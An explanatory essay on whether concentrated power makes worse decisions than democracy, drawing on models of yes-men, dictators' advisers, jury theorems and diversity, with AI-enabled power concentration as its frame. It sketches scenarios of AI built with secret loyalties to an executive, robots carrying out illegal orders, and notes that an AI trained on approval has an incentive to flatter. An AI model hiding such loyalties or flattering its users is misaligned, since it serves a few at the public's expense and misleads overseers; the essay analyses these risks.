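# Whether concentrated power makes worse decisions than democracy in the age of AI

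## What is being compared, and what would count as a worse decision?

The common claim that concentrated power makes worse decisions than democracy is plausible, but it combines several questions that may well have different answers. Concentrated power means control over the important decisions by very few people, whether through a state, a company or AI systems. People who make the claim usually argue that subordinates who fear the ruler withhold bad news, so the ruler acts on a false picture of the country. In a democracy, they argue, newspapers, courts, opposition parties and voters expose mistakes and can force a change.

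Artificial intelligence has made the dispute more pressing because it may change how many people a ruler needs. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The leader of anything that large has to pay, persuade or frighten all those people, and some of them can refuse. A small group with a large AI workforce would not need their cooperation. Anthropic develops the AI model Claude and wants it to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. One reason it gives is that such grabs have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, and AI could do their work instead.

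The research organisation Forethought assessed the danger in April 2025. Its assessment is a forecast that assumes AI far more capable than the systems of that time.

### Authority, information and execution

Decision-making is centralised when one person or a small group has the final say and others cannot block, reverse or bypass their decisions. This definition concerns authority. Information and execution can also be centralised, and any of the three can be centralised without the others.

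Authority to launch US nuclear weapons is highly centralized, because the president alone can give the order. But the warning of an attack would come from satellites and radar crews, and officers in many places would have to carry out the order. A national weather service centralizes information. It gathers readings from every station into one forecast, but farmers and airlines decide for themselves how to respond. The US Bureau of Engraving and Printing centralizes execution. It prints all of the country's paper money, but the Federal Reserve decides how many notes to order.

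At OpenAI, AI agents already carry out a good deal of the research work, while people keep the authority to direct it. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These are OpenAI's own preliminary measurements, and hours of running time are a poor guide to how much useful work gets done.

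The people who carry out a decision can often block it, which limits the authority of whoever made it. A dictator may have the formal power to order soldiers to fire on a crowd, but they may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the point that even dictators rely on others, because military force needs personnel and government action needs civil servants, and that this reliance spreads power through society. If AI systems that obey one person replaced the soldiers and civil servants, that person's authority would grow without any change to the constitution.

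"Centralised" and "autocratic" also mean different things. In a decentralised democracy, many people and bodies make decisions, and the governed can remove their rulers. A country can have either feature without the other. Since 1997, an unelected committee of nine at the Bank of England has set the United Kingdom's interest rate. Ministers cannot overrule it in ordinary times, though Parliament could take the power back by passing a law. So a democracy can centralise a decision, within limits and for as long as its legislature allows it. The United Arab Emirates is the reverse case. Its seven emirates have hereditary rulers whom nobody can vote out, but each emirate controls its own oil and runs many of its own affairs. China is in between, because one party has the final say over everything but provincial and local governments do most of the public spending.

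Researchers who compare countries mostly sort them by whether they hold free elections, so a finding that autocracies do badly does not necessarily mean that centralisation does badly. Autocracies also differ greatly. In a personalist regime, one leader dominates the party, the army and the security services, while in other autocracies a committee or ruling party can restrain the leader. Grouping these regimes together may hide most of the relevant differences.

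### Four ways to score decisions

Decision quality is how well choices serve a stated goal. A single decision is weak evidence of it, because a sensible choice can fail and a reckless one can succeed. Judging it requires looking at many decisions, and the conclusion can depend on how they are weighed together.

Suppose two governments each make ten decisions, and someone scores every decision by its benefit to the public. Government A gains 8 points nine times and loses 40 points once. Government B gains 2 points five times and 4 points five times. The averages are (72 − 40) / 10 = 3.2 for A and 30 / 10 = 3.0 for B, so A decides slightly better on average. But A's results vary much more. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average, is 14.4 for A and 1 for B. A's worst decision loses 40 points, while B's worst gains 2.

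Which government is better depends on what a loss of 40 means to the people who bear it. An investor with shares in a hundred companies can absorb one bankruptcy, but a citizen lives in one country, and other countries' successes don't make up for its failures. If the loss is a famine, later gains do nothing for the people who died in it. When a decision affects all of humanity, no other country is left to offset the loss. So a respectable average record for centralised rule, if there is one, would not settle the dispute.

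The remaining criterion is speed, which includes both the time a government takes to decide and the time it takes to undo a mistake. If cases of a disease double every three days, a government that waits nine days faces eight times as many, so a rough response taken at once may work better than a careful one taken late. How quickly a mistake is undone depends on error correction, the means by which a system notices and reverses bad decisions, such as a free press, courts and elections. A lone ruler can often decide faster than a parliament but will not necessarily change course faster, and a wrong policy that lasts ten years can easily do more harm than the months a parliament would have spent debating.

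AI may make the worst case last longer. Human dictators die, as 80,000 Hours notes, and until now their deaths have ended many bad policies. A government run by AI systems could perhaps keep a dead ruler's aims in force indefinitely. Strikes and uprisings would also have little effect if machines did all the work and fighting.

### Good for whom?

To score a decision, someone has to choose the goal it is scored against. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government had the Chinese population kill sparrows because sparrows eat grain. Sparrows also eat insects, which did more damage to the crops once the birds were gone, so the decision failed by the ruler's own standard. Leopold II of Belgium wanted money from the Congo Free State, and by that standard his policy worked for years, although it forced Africans to gather rubber and an enormous number of people died.

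Concentrated power can produce decisions that hurt both the public and the rulers, or decisions that benefit the rulers at the public's expense. Both kinds are bad if the goal is the welfare of the people being ruled, but they need different explanations. Anyone who claims the first has to show that rulers misjudge their own interests. The second claim only requires showing that the rulers' interests differ from the public's and that nobody can make the rulers care.

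People can object to concentrated power even if they think it produces good decisions. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a future in which most people live comfortably on handouts while a handful of others settle every important political question. She thinks this would be much less good than a future with proper representation. Part of that judgement rests on the value of having a say, which a person could defend even if the handful decided well. Another part concerns the quality of the decisions, because a small group might never question its own values. It could then achieve every goal it set and still have chosen the wrong goals. To illustrate the risk, 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

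### Ignorance, incompetence and bad aims

A ruler might export grain during a famine for three different reasons. He may be ignorant of the shortage because local officials told him the granaries were full. If so, he may be in an information bubble, a state in which a leader hears mostly what confirms existing beliefs because others filter out the rest. He may instead be incompetent, with the true figures in hand but a mistaken belief that the export earnings will buy food in time. Or his aims may be the problem, if he knows that people will starve and would rather have the foreign currency. An observer abroad would see the same exports in all three cases. Real disasters usually involve a mix of these causes, and historians disagree about the proportions.

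The argument that bad news fails to reach the top explains bad decisions caused by ignorance. It also explains some caused by incompetence, since open criticism can expose bad reasoning as well as false figures. It doesn't explain decisions caused by bad aims, and if anything, accurate information makes a ruler with bad aims more dangerous, because it helps him find the people he wants to hurt and waste less effort.

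How much AI could improve centralised rule therefore depends on how much of the past damage came from ignorance. Readers debated this in the comments on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes posted online. One argued that power doesn't change a ruler's values but does distort his picture of the world, because underlings have a strong incentive to misreport things in ways that flatter him. He thought AI that reliably did what its operator wanted would end the misreporting, so a seizure of power might turn out less badly than people fear. He added that keeping altruistic people in charge would take massive changes. Another reader replied that most people can be corrupted by power and are indifferent to abuses of groups they don't belong to, and that bigger differences in power would make this worse.

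80,000 Hours mostly sides with the pessimist because people who are willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and a ruler whose position is secure has no incentive to keep serving anyone else. It acknowledges that a fully secure ruler would lose the usual motive for repression, which is fear of being overthrown, though spite and fanaticism would remain. Nobody has yet been in this situation, so it seems unwise to be confident either way. But the reasoning does show that better information would fix only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part.

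### What concentration through AI could look like

In the simplest case, a head of state acquires AI systems that answer to him. Forethought describes a military that buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when they conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. In another of its scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch with instructions to put his directives first and only minimal checks on legality.

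Power could also concentrate in a company. If one developer's AI began to improve itself and pulled far ahead of its competitors, the developer might gain a monopoly worth trillions of dollars a year, a route that 80,000 Hours itself calls speculative. Its chief executive might also have the company's systems build secret loyalties into later models, including ones that governments and armies later buy.

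A single national AI project would combine the state and the leading developers in one organization. 80,000 Hours imagines an American version with a nine-member council of officials and laboratory executives. One company holds three seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block that company's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is dropped. Although nine people share the authority and the company has a minority of the votes, it gets its way because it controls the information.

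People who want to prevent one of these outcomes can end up recommending another. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues for the opposite policy in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that calls for central management come with every major technological revolution. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Perhaps none of these forms will come about, because several developers stay level with one another or legislatures and courts respond in time.

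### The main positions

Many critics of concentrated power argue that rulers make mistakes because people are too afraid to tell them the truth. Other critics focus on resilience. If many people decide separately, a mistake by one of them stays small and the rest can copy whoever did better, so the advantage should appear in the worst cases even if the averages are close. In response, some argue that the main weakness of central rule was ignorance, and that AI may fix this by collecting knowledge that no ministry could gather and reporting it without fear. Others defend concentration only for very dangerous technologies, because each additional person with access adds another chance of catastrophe. Some researchers doubt that the type of regime matters much to results after accounting for a country's wealth, its geography and the competence of its officials.

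## Why does bad news fail to reach a powerful ruler?

The usual explanation, that officials are afraid, is incomplete, because an intelligent ruler who wants the truth and knows they are afraid could discount what they tell him. Economists and political scientists have proposed several other mechanisms, some of which work even when nobody is afraid.

### Silence and the dictator's dilemma

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for when people publicly state a view they don't hold because stating their real one could endanger or disadvantage them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that this misleads other citizens as well as the ruler. People judge how risky it is to speak openly partly by how many others already do, so the same private opinions can produce either silence or an uprising.

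Suppose ten ministers all privately think that a planned dam will collapse. One will say so even if nobody else does, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the tenth. The first objection sets off the rest, and the ruler hears all ten. Now suppose the boldest minister has just become a father and will speak only if someone else goes first. Nobody speaks, so the ruler sees unanimous support for the dam, and each minister may think that he alone had doubts. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including dissidents. The theory is hard to test because people hide the opinions it relies on until they are free to state them, and by then they have reasons to exaggerate how much they had hated the old regime.

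Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, looked at this silence from the ruler's side. *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) describes the dictator's dilemma: the more a dictator represses people, the more afraid they are to show discontent, and the less he knows about how much support he has. Loyal subjects and frightened ones both applaud. More repression removes some enemies, but the others learn to hide better. Wintrobe thought that dictators respond partly by overpaying the army and other groups they depend on, since they can't tell how much would be enough. They overpay out of ignorance, even if nobody tells them a specific lie.

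### Reporting what the boss believes

In an ordinary firm, a candid employee usually risks no more than a missed bonus, and that can be enough to distort his reports. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion whenever the supervisor judges their work subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post explaining the model, describes a boss who needs to estimate some number. An employee can estimate it more precisely the harder he works, and the boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

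Whether this encourages honesty depends on how much the employee knows about the boss's opinion. If he knows nothing, his best guess at the number is also his best guess at the boss's estimate, and he may as well report it. Once he gets a hint, he shades his report towards the boss. Say a minister believes that a province will harvest 100,000 tonnes of grain and an inspector measures the fields and gets 60,000. If the inspector has heard the minister's figure, the report that pays best is 100,000, and he could have written it without leaving his office. (An AI system trained on its user's approval has a similar incentive.)

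The minister could pay the inspector a flat wage instead of rewarding agreement. Prendergast found that firms may do best to keep their workers honest by giving up incentive pay, but then the inspector has less reason to measure carefully. Prendergast also found that the pressure to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. This seems plausible, since a ruler has little reason to consult people who repeat what he already thinks.

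A dictator gives speeches, so everyone who reports to him knows what he expects to hear, whereas a middle manager can keep his views to himself. Subordinates should be less likely to tell the ruler what he expects to hear when the truth comes out soon afterwards, because he can then reward accuracy. If an engineer says that a weak bridge is sound, the ruler will find out when a heavy lorry crosses it, but a report on the morale of a foreign army isn't tested until the war starts.

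### How small omissions add up

Rulers rarely hear directly from the inspector who finds a problem. Suppose news of a disaster in a distant province has to pass through the village, the district, the province and the ministry. Each layer passes on bad news with probability 0.7 and otherwise reports that all is well. The news then reaches the ruler with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. The ruler never hears about roughly three in four disasters, even though every official is honest most of the time.

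The ruler receives a report that all is well. A disaster would have produced that report with probability 0.76, and a province without one always produces it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a disaster given the report is

(0.2 × 0.76) / (0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16.

The whole apparatus of government has moved his estimate from 20% to 16%.

If an independent press would reveal a disaster 60% of the time and has reported none, the ruler's estimate falls to about 7%, because the newspapers would probably have reported a disaster. The probability that a disaster happened and neither officials nor journalists reported it is 0.2 × 0.76 × 0.4, or about 0.06, which gives an estimate of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.8). If the ruler censors the newspapers until they would reveal only 5% of disasters, their silence is almost no evidence that all is well, and his estimate goes back up to 15%. The calculation assumes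 that journalists find things out for themselves. If they mostly reprint what the ministry gives them, their silence lowers his estimate by less.

A ruler who does this arithmetic correctly knows that he is badly informed and can send someone to look. He gets into trouble when he overestimates how often his officials pass on bad news. If he believes that each layer does so 95% of the time, he will infer a 4% chance of disaster from the same report when the true figure is 16%. The dictator's dilemma suggests that he will often make this mistake, because officials who conceal bad news also conceal how often they do it.

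### Loyal advisers and competent ones

Many rulers have poor advisers even though they choose them. Egorov and Sonin (2011) argued in *Dictators and their Viziers* that weak rulers do this deliberately, because a competent vizier is better at telling which plotters could succeed and is therefore more dangerous to employ. Pay and threats solve only part of the problem, because a dictator can punish someone for joining a plot only if he survives it. According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, theirs was the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

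*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) extends the idea to show how a regime can get worse over time. In each period of the model, the ruler is vulnerable to a challenger with probability q. He can choose a safe policy, which lowers his payoff, or a risky one, which doesn't but removes him from power if he is vulnerable. He doesn't know whether he is vulnerable, so he appoints an adviser. The adviser's competence, θ, is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, and ranges from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1.

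If the adviser sees danger and says so, the ruler plays safe, survives and pays him a wage w. The adviser may instead say that all is well. If the ruler really is vulnerable, he then falls, and the challenger gives the adviser a reward R. If the adviser misread the situation, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and inflicts a punishment π. The adviser therefore lies only if R is larger than

w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π).

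This threshold falls as θ rises, so it takes a smaller bribe to turn a better adviser.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 9. A mediocre adviser reads the situation correctly 80% of the time. When he sees signs of danger, the chance that the ruler is vulnerable is only 50%, given how often he is wrong, so he won't lie for less than 11. An adviser who is right 95% of the time can be 83% sure that the same signs are correct, and he will lie for anything above about 3.1.

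Suppose that 30% of sharp advisers, but only 1% of mediocre ones, have good enough prospects under the challenger to betray the ruler. The ruler then falls in about 7% of periods with a sharp adviser, mostly through betrayal, and in about 4% with a mediocre one, almost always through honest error. But the mediocre adviser also raises many more false alarms, so the ruler takes needless precautions in about 16% of periods instead of 3%. He should prefer the mediocre adviser if staying in office is worth more than about six times what he gives up to take the precautions. Egorov and Sonin prove more generally that the more a ruler has to lose, the less competent the adviser he picks.

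### How repression raises the stakes

How much a ruler stands to lose if he is overthrown depends on how he has treated the rivals he defeated. In the model, the winner of each struggle decides whether to execute the loser. An execution may give him a period without any challenger, but it also gives him a reputation as a killer. Whoever defeats him later will be afraid to leave him alive because he might return to power. Once he has killed one rival, he has no good name left to protect, so he kills the next one too. Because losing office now means death, it is rational for him to replace able advisers with loyal ones, and the quality of his decisions falls.

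In Egorov and Sonin's model, however, a frightened ruler picks the adviser who makes him less likely to fall, and the errors he accepts in return are needless precautions, not disastrous wars. Explaining a blunder like the 2022 invasion of Ukraine requires a further assumption that the same weak advisers also counsel him on matters where nobody is plotting. Egorov and Sonin make this assumption when they attribute the historical disasters they list to inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, rather than to treason. The assumption is reasonable, but it extends the model by analogy and is not part of what they prove.

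The downward spiral is also only one possible outcome. The model always has an equilibrium in which every winner represses, because a leader who expects to be killed on losing office gains nothing by sparing rivals. Under some conditions it also has an equilibrium in which winners spare losers, who can then return to power. This second equilibrium is easier to sustain when leaders greatly fear execution and when killing a rival does little to prevent new challenges. Egorov and Sonin note that of the 54 men who led Mexico in the nineteenth century, 17 held the office more than once. These rulers had less to fear from defeat and could risk having better advisers.

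A council also helps. With two advisers whose information is partly independent, the ruler learns more, and a traitor must worry that his colleague will tell the truth. The ruler can therefore employ more capable advisers, although he still chooses less capable ones when he has more at stake. Regular turnover may help even more. Egorov argued in Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) that China's previous three presidents, who each ruled for about a decade, kept "resetting the clock", and that the removal of presidential term limits under Xi Jinping may end this. If he is right, the mechanism should be strongest in long-lived personalist regimes and much weaker in autocracies that replace their leaders on schedule.

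The evidence for the full cycle is mostly a list of catastrophes. Egorov and Sonin's 2023 version of the paper opened with the claim that "many, if not most" personalistic dictatorships end up making a disastrous decision. The 2026 version says only that many dictatorships do. Neither version counts the dictators who repressed their rivals, surrounded themselves with loyalists and avoided disaster. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their earlier model a "toy model", the kind that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts. It seems right to treat the later model the same way.

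### Rulers who hear the truth and ignore it

Honest advisers can't help a ruler who doesn't listen to them. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies on whether power makes people take less advice. In one, 208 people about to start a business degree rated their own power at work, and about four co-workers of each person rated how much that person took other people's opinions into account. Co-workers rated those who reported more power as taking less advice, but the relationship was weak, with a standardised coefficient of −0.12. In another, 63 students guessed the tuition fees of seven universities and could revise their guesses after seeing someone else's. The students who felt more powerful in their relationships revised less.

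These two studies can't show that power was the cause, since confident people may be more likely to gain power. So the researchers also ran experiments. They asked 254 adults to estimate the value of the coins in three jars. They had one group write about a time when they had power, another about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's estimates and could change their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the other person's estimates, with 0 for ignoring them and 1 for adopting them.

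People who had written about having power moved their estimates 19% of the way toward the advice, compared with 28% for those who had written about lacking it and 26% for the control group. The high-power group was also more confident in its first estimates, though these were no more accurate than the other groups'. The advice was the correct answer, rounded to the nearest dollar, so all three groups gave it too little weight, and writing about having power made this worse.

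The last experiment, with 126 students, used real advice of varying quality. High-power students gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and low-power students gave it 0.25. The high-power students' final guesses at tuition fees were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the low-power students. If power made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 9% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that power reduces advice-taking than that it reduces accuracy.

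Writing about power for a few minutes, as people did in these experiments, is very different from commanding an army for twenty years. The advisers in the experiments also had no reason to lie, whereas a ruler surrounded by flatterers should discount much of what he hears, and needs to discount the reassurance without dismissing the warnings. *Set up for a Fall*, a survey-based study of American chief executives, comes closer to real power. It found that flattery and agreement from colleagues made chief executives more overconfident about their strategic judgement, and that overconfident ones were less likely to change strategy when the firm was doing badly. If the same holds for heads of state, flattery both replaces accurate reports and makes the ruler less willing to believe any that reach him.

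### What autocrats use instead of a free press

Autocrats know about this problem, and many work hard to find out what their subjects think. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) uses archives from communist Europe, especially Bulgaria, and Chinese material to show how much information they collected. The secret police reported on public opinion. Journalists wrote uncensored bulletins that only senior officials could read. Citizens sent in complaints about housing, shortages and corrupt local bosses, which the party counted and analysed. Complaints have an advantage over informers' reports because people volunteer them and want something done. A fall in complaints could be bad news if it meant that people no longer expected the party to help.

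Some autocrats also tolerate a partly free press. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in a 2009 paper that a dictator needs independent news to check on his bureaucrats, but the same news helps citizens organise against him. A ruler who relies on oil income can put up with a lazy bureaucracy, so he has less to gain from letting journalists expose it. The three economists found that non-democracies with more oil tended to have less free media.

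These substitutes weaken the simple version of the argument a good deal, because a dictator without a free press may still learn of disasters in other ways. In the example with four layers, if a petition office would catch 40% of disasters and has received no complaint, the ruler's estimate falls from 16% to about 10%. That is well over half the reduction the free press achieved.

But the substitutes have weaknesses that a free press doesn't. The head of the secret police is also a subordinate, with the same reasons as any other to tell the ruler what he already believes. Petitions work only while people think complaining is safe, and the officials accused in them may be able to stop them, as happened in China during the Great Leap Forward. A ruler who depends on someone for information also gives that person power over him. Egorov and Sonin treat this as a form of power-sharing, whether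 the source is a newspaper or an adviser, and it gives an insecure ruler a reason to cut off the sources he most needs.

If a famine is reported only in a confidential bulletin and not in the newspapers, the response depends on the ruler who reads it. East Germany's secret police employed around 90,000 people in 1989 and sent the leadership accurate reports of growing discontent. Erich Honecker, who led the country until that October, said afterwards that he had largely disregarded them because he could read the same things in the Western media.

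### The dismissal of a statistician

Elected leaders also punish people who report bad news. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts jobs, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Revisions are routine, because many employers send in their figures late, but these were unusually large. Within hours President Donald Trump ordered that the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, be fired, and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the numbers to make him look bad.

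This is close to the situation in Prendergast's model. The president had publicly said that the economy was booming, and he judged the official who reported otherwise by how far her figures were from his opinion. Staff at the bureau, and at the agencies that measure inflation, disease or pollution, could infer that they would be judged the same way. This can do damage even if nobody forges a statistic, because a statistician with two defensible methods may just choose the one that produces the more welcome number.

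But the bureau kept publishing the figures. Career staff compile the jobs report from surveys, and the commissioner sees it only once they have finished. McEntarfer's deputy took over, and five weeks later the bureau published worse news. Employers had added 22,000 jobs in August, and a revision turned June's small gain into a loss of 13,000. To replace McEntarfer, Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau. The job requires Senate confirmation, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September after some Republican senators expressed doubts.

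Other people could also check the government's figures. Employers file payroll records with the states for unemployment insurance, a private payroll company publishes its own monthly estimate, and the Federal Reserve has economists who would notice if the official numbers stopped matching the rest. William Beach, who had run the bureau during part of Trump's first term, called the dismissal groundless, and newspapers printed what he said. To hide a recession, a president would have had to silence all of these people, and he could dismiss only some of them. But none of them could give McEntarfer her job back or find out whether her former colleagues had become more careful about what they reported.

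## When do many decision-makers do better than one?

People with accurate statistics can still misjudge what to do. Mathematicians and economists have worked out when a group of fallible people will choose better than one fallible person. The conditions are demanding, and democracies only partly meet them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest result in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. If p is above 0.5, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If p is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

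Suppose each voter is independently right 55% of the time. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57. With 101 voters, about 56 are right on average, and at least 51, a majority, are right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. A ruler who was right 80% of the time would be right more often than any one of the 101 voters, but slightly less often than their majority.

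The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a dam will hold. How much a country should spend on pensions depends partly on what people value, so a majority can settle that question without having found a right answer.

### When voters make the same mistakes

Real voters don't err independently. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another in the polling station, but they still share newspapers, schools and ways of thinking. These common causes tend to make their errors coincide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. One standard model adds an opinion leader whom voters sometimes copy, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into ordinary measures of correlation.

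Suppose the leader is a television commentator who is right 55% of the time, like everyone else. Each of the 101 voters adopts his view with probability 0.2 and otherwise judges independently. When the commentator is right, each voter is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64, and the majority is almost always right. When he is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, and the majority is wrong about 89% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% if all the voters judged independently. With a million voters, it would be right 55% of the time, as often as the commentator. In an electorate that large, the majority does no better than the commentator whenever each voter copies him with a probability above 1/11.

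Misleading evidence has the same effect even if nobody copies anybody. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem for voters who are competent on most questions but not all. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy can't rise above roughly the chance that the available evidence supports the right answer. If the evidence is misleading on a quarter of questions, even an enormous electorate will get about a quarter of them wrong. Adding voters therefore helps less than adding independent sources of information. Twelve ministers who all read the same confidential bulletin may judge little better than one, and the same may be true of millions of voters who watch the same state broadcaster.

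A formula from survey statistics shows how quickly the advantage of numbers shrinks when votes are correlated. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, then N votes carry about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 101 votes count as about nine, and adding more voters can't raise that number above ten. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of nine independent voters would be right about 62% of the time. The conversion is rough because groups with the same correlation can differ in how often their majorities are wrong.

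*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the formula to teams of AI agents that answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty copies of one model gave no more variety of answers than a single copy, mostly because their first answers already agreed. On mathematical word problems, their first answers varied more, but after debating they had about as much variety as two independent agents. Thirty agents that revised without seeing the others' work had about as much as six. Mixing models from different developers helped, but changing how the agents communicated did not. The models were mostly small, and stronger ones may behave differently, but a ruler who consults thirty copies of one system probably gets fewer than thirty independent opinions.

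Discussion also makes people's errors more alike, but it can improve each person's judgement by giving everyone evidence that only some had before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually helps, though a confident speaker can sometimes lead a whole group astray.

### Can diverse groups beat able ones?

Condorcet also assumed that everyone is equally competent. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority about 90% of the time, more often than the 101 voters do. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that for an arbitrary sequence of voters the theorem will almost certainly fail, unless better-informed people's votes count for more. Real electorates aren't arbitrary sequences, but the result shows that nobody can assume voters are as competent as the theorem requires.

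One response is that a group also needs people who think differently. Hong and Page tested this with a simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They placed 2,000 points on a circle, gave each a random value between 0 and 100, and created simple programs to search for high values. Each program had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved clockwise by one of these lengths whenever that took it to a higher value, and stopped when none of the three did. In a team, each program started where the last one had stopped, and the search ended when no program could find a higher value.

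In one typical run, the ten best programs scored 87.1 on average when working alone, and ten chosen at random scored 85.6. As teams, the best ten scored 93.2 and the random ten scored 94.7. The best programs had similar step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Over fifty trials, the random teams averaged 94.5 and the best teams 92.6, but the gap was less than one point with teams of twenty. Hong and Page, who summed up their findings as "diversity trumps ability", also proved that, under certain conditions, a random group outperforms a group of the best.

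The political theorist Hélène Landemore built an argument for democracy on this work, most fully in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argued that because nobody knows in advance which perspective a future political problem will require, the safest way to include it is to include everyone, or a random sample of everyone. A small group of the cleverest people might share a blind spot.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that no single problem solver always finds the best answer and that all of them together always do, so it follows easily that the whole set beats any one of them. The group of "the best" consists of copies of one solver. Thompson illustrated this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six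 solvers. The best fifty of 10,000 rolls will all be the top solver, and the theorem assumes that fifty copies of a solver achieve no more than one. An employer can't hire fifty copies of a job applicant, and fifty similar people would divide up the work.

Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the typical random team, so she attributed the original result to randomness. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity did explain that result and that the measure was flawed.

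Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that helps show which part of the claim is true. In engineering terms, four pump designs deliver 25, 50, 75 and 100 litres a minute. Anna can improve the 25-litre design to 50 and the 75-litre design to 100. Boris can only improve the 50 to 75, and Carla can only improve the 25 to 50. Starting from a random design and working alone, Anna reaches 75 litres on average, and Boris and Carla each reach about 69. Anna and Boris together always reach 100. Two people with Anna's skills still average 75, and so do Anna and Carla, even though Carla does as well alone as Boris. Boris helps because he can improve the 50-litre design, which Anna can't.

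Romaniega shows that ability beats diversity under more realistic assumptions, including that no problem solver is duplicated. He thinks Landemore's argument, properly applied, would support giving more power to competent people. The model also gives all the solvers the same goal, whereas citizens often disagree about what counts as an improvement. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication and analysis of the original models, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Landemore's point about shared blind spots still seems defensible, but the models do not justify the claim that a random group will generally outperform an expert one.

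### One approval or two

Voting is one way to combine judgements. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two others. In a polyarchy, any one of several reviewers can approve a project, as when an entrepreneur asks one bank after another for a loan. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level.

Suppose each reviewer independently accepts a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If either of two reviewers can approve a project, a good one fails only when both reject it, so 1 − 0.3² = 91% of good projects pass, along with 1 − 0.7² = 51% of bad ones. If both must approve, 0.7² = 49% of good projects and 0.3² = 9% of bad ones pass. The table shows the results for 100 proposals, half of them good, when each approved good project adds 1 point and the loss from each approved bad one varies.

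| Who must approve | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Net points if a bad project loses 0.5 | Loses 1 | Loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 70% | 30% | 27.5 | 20 | −10 |
| Either of two | 91% | 51% | 32.8 | 20 | −31 |
| Both of two | 49% | 9% | 22.3 | 20 | 11 |
| Two of three | 78% | 22% | 33.8 | 28.4 | 6.8 |

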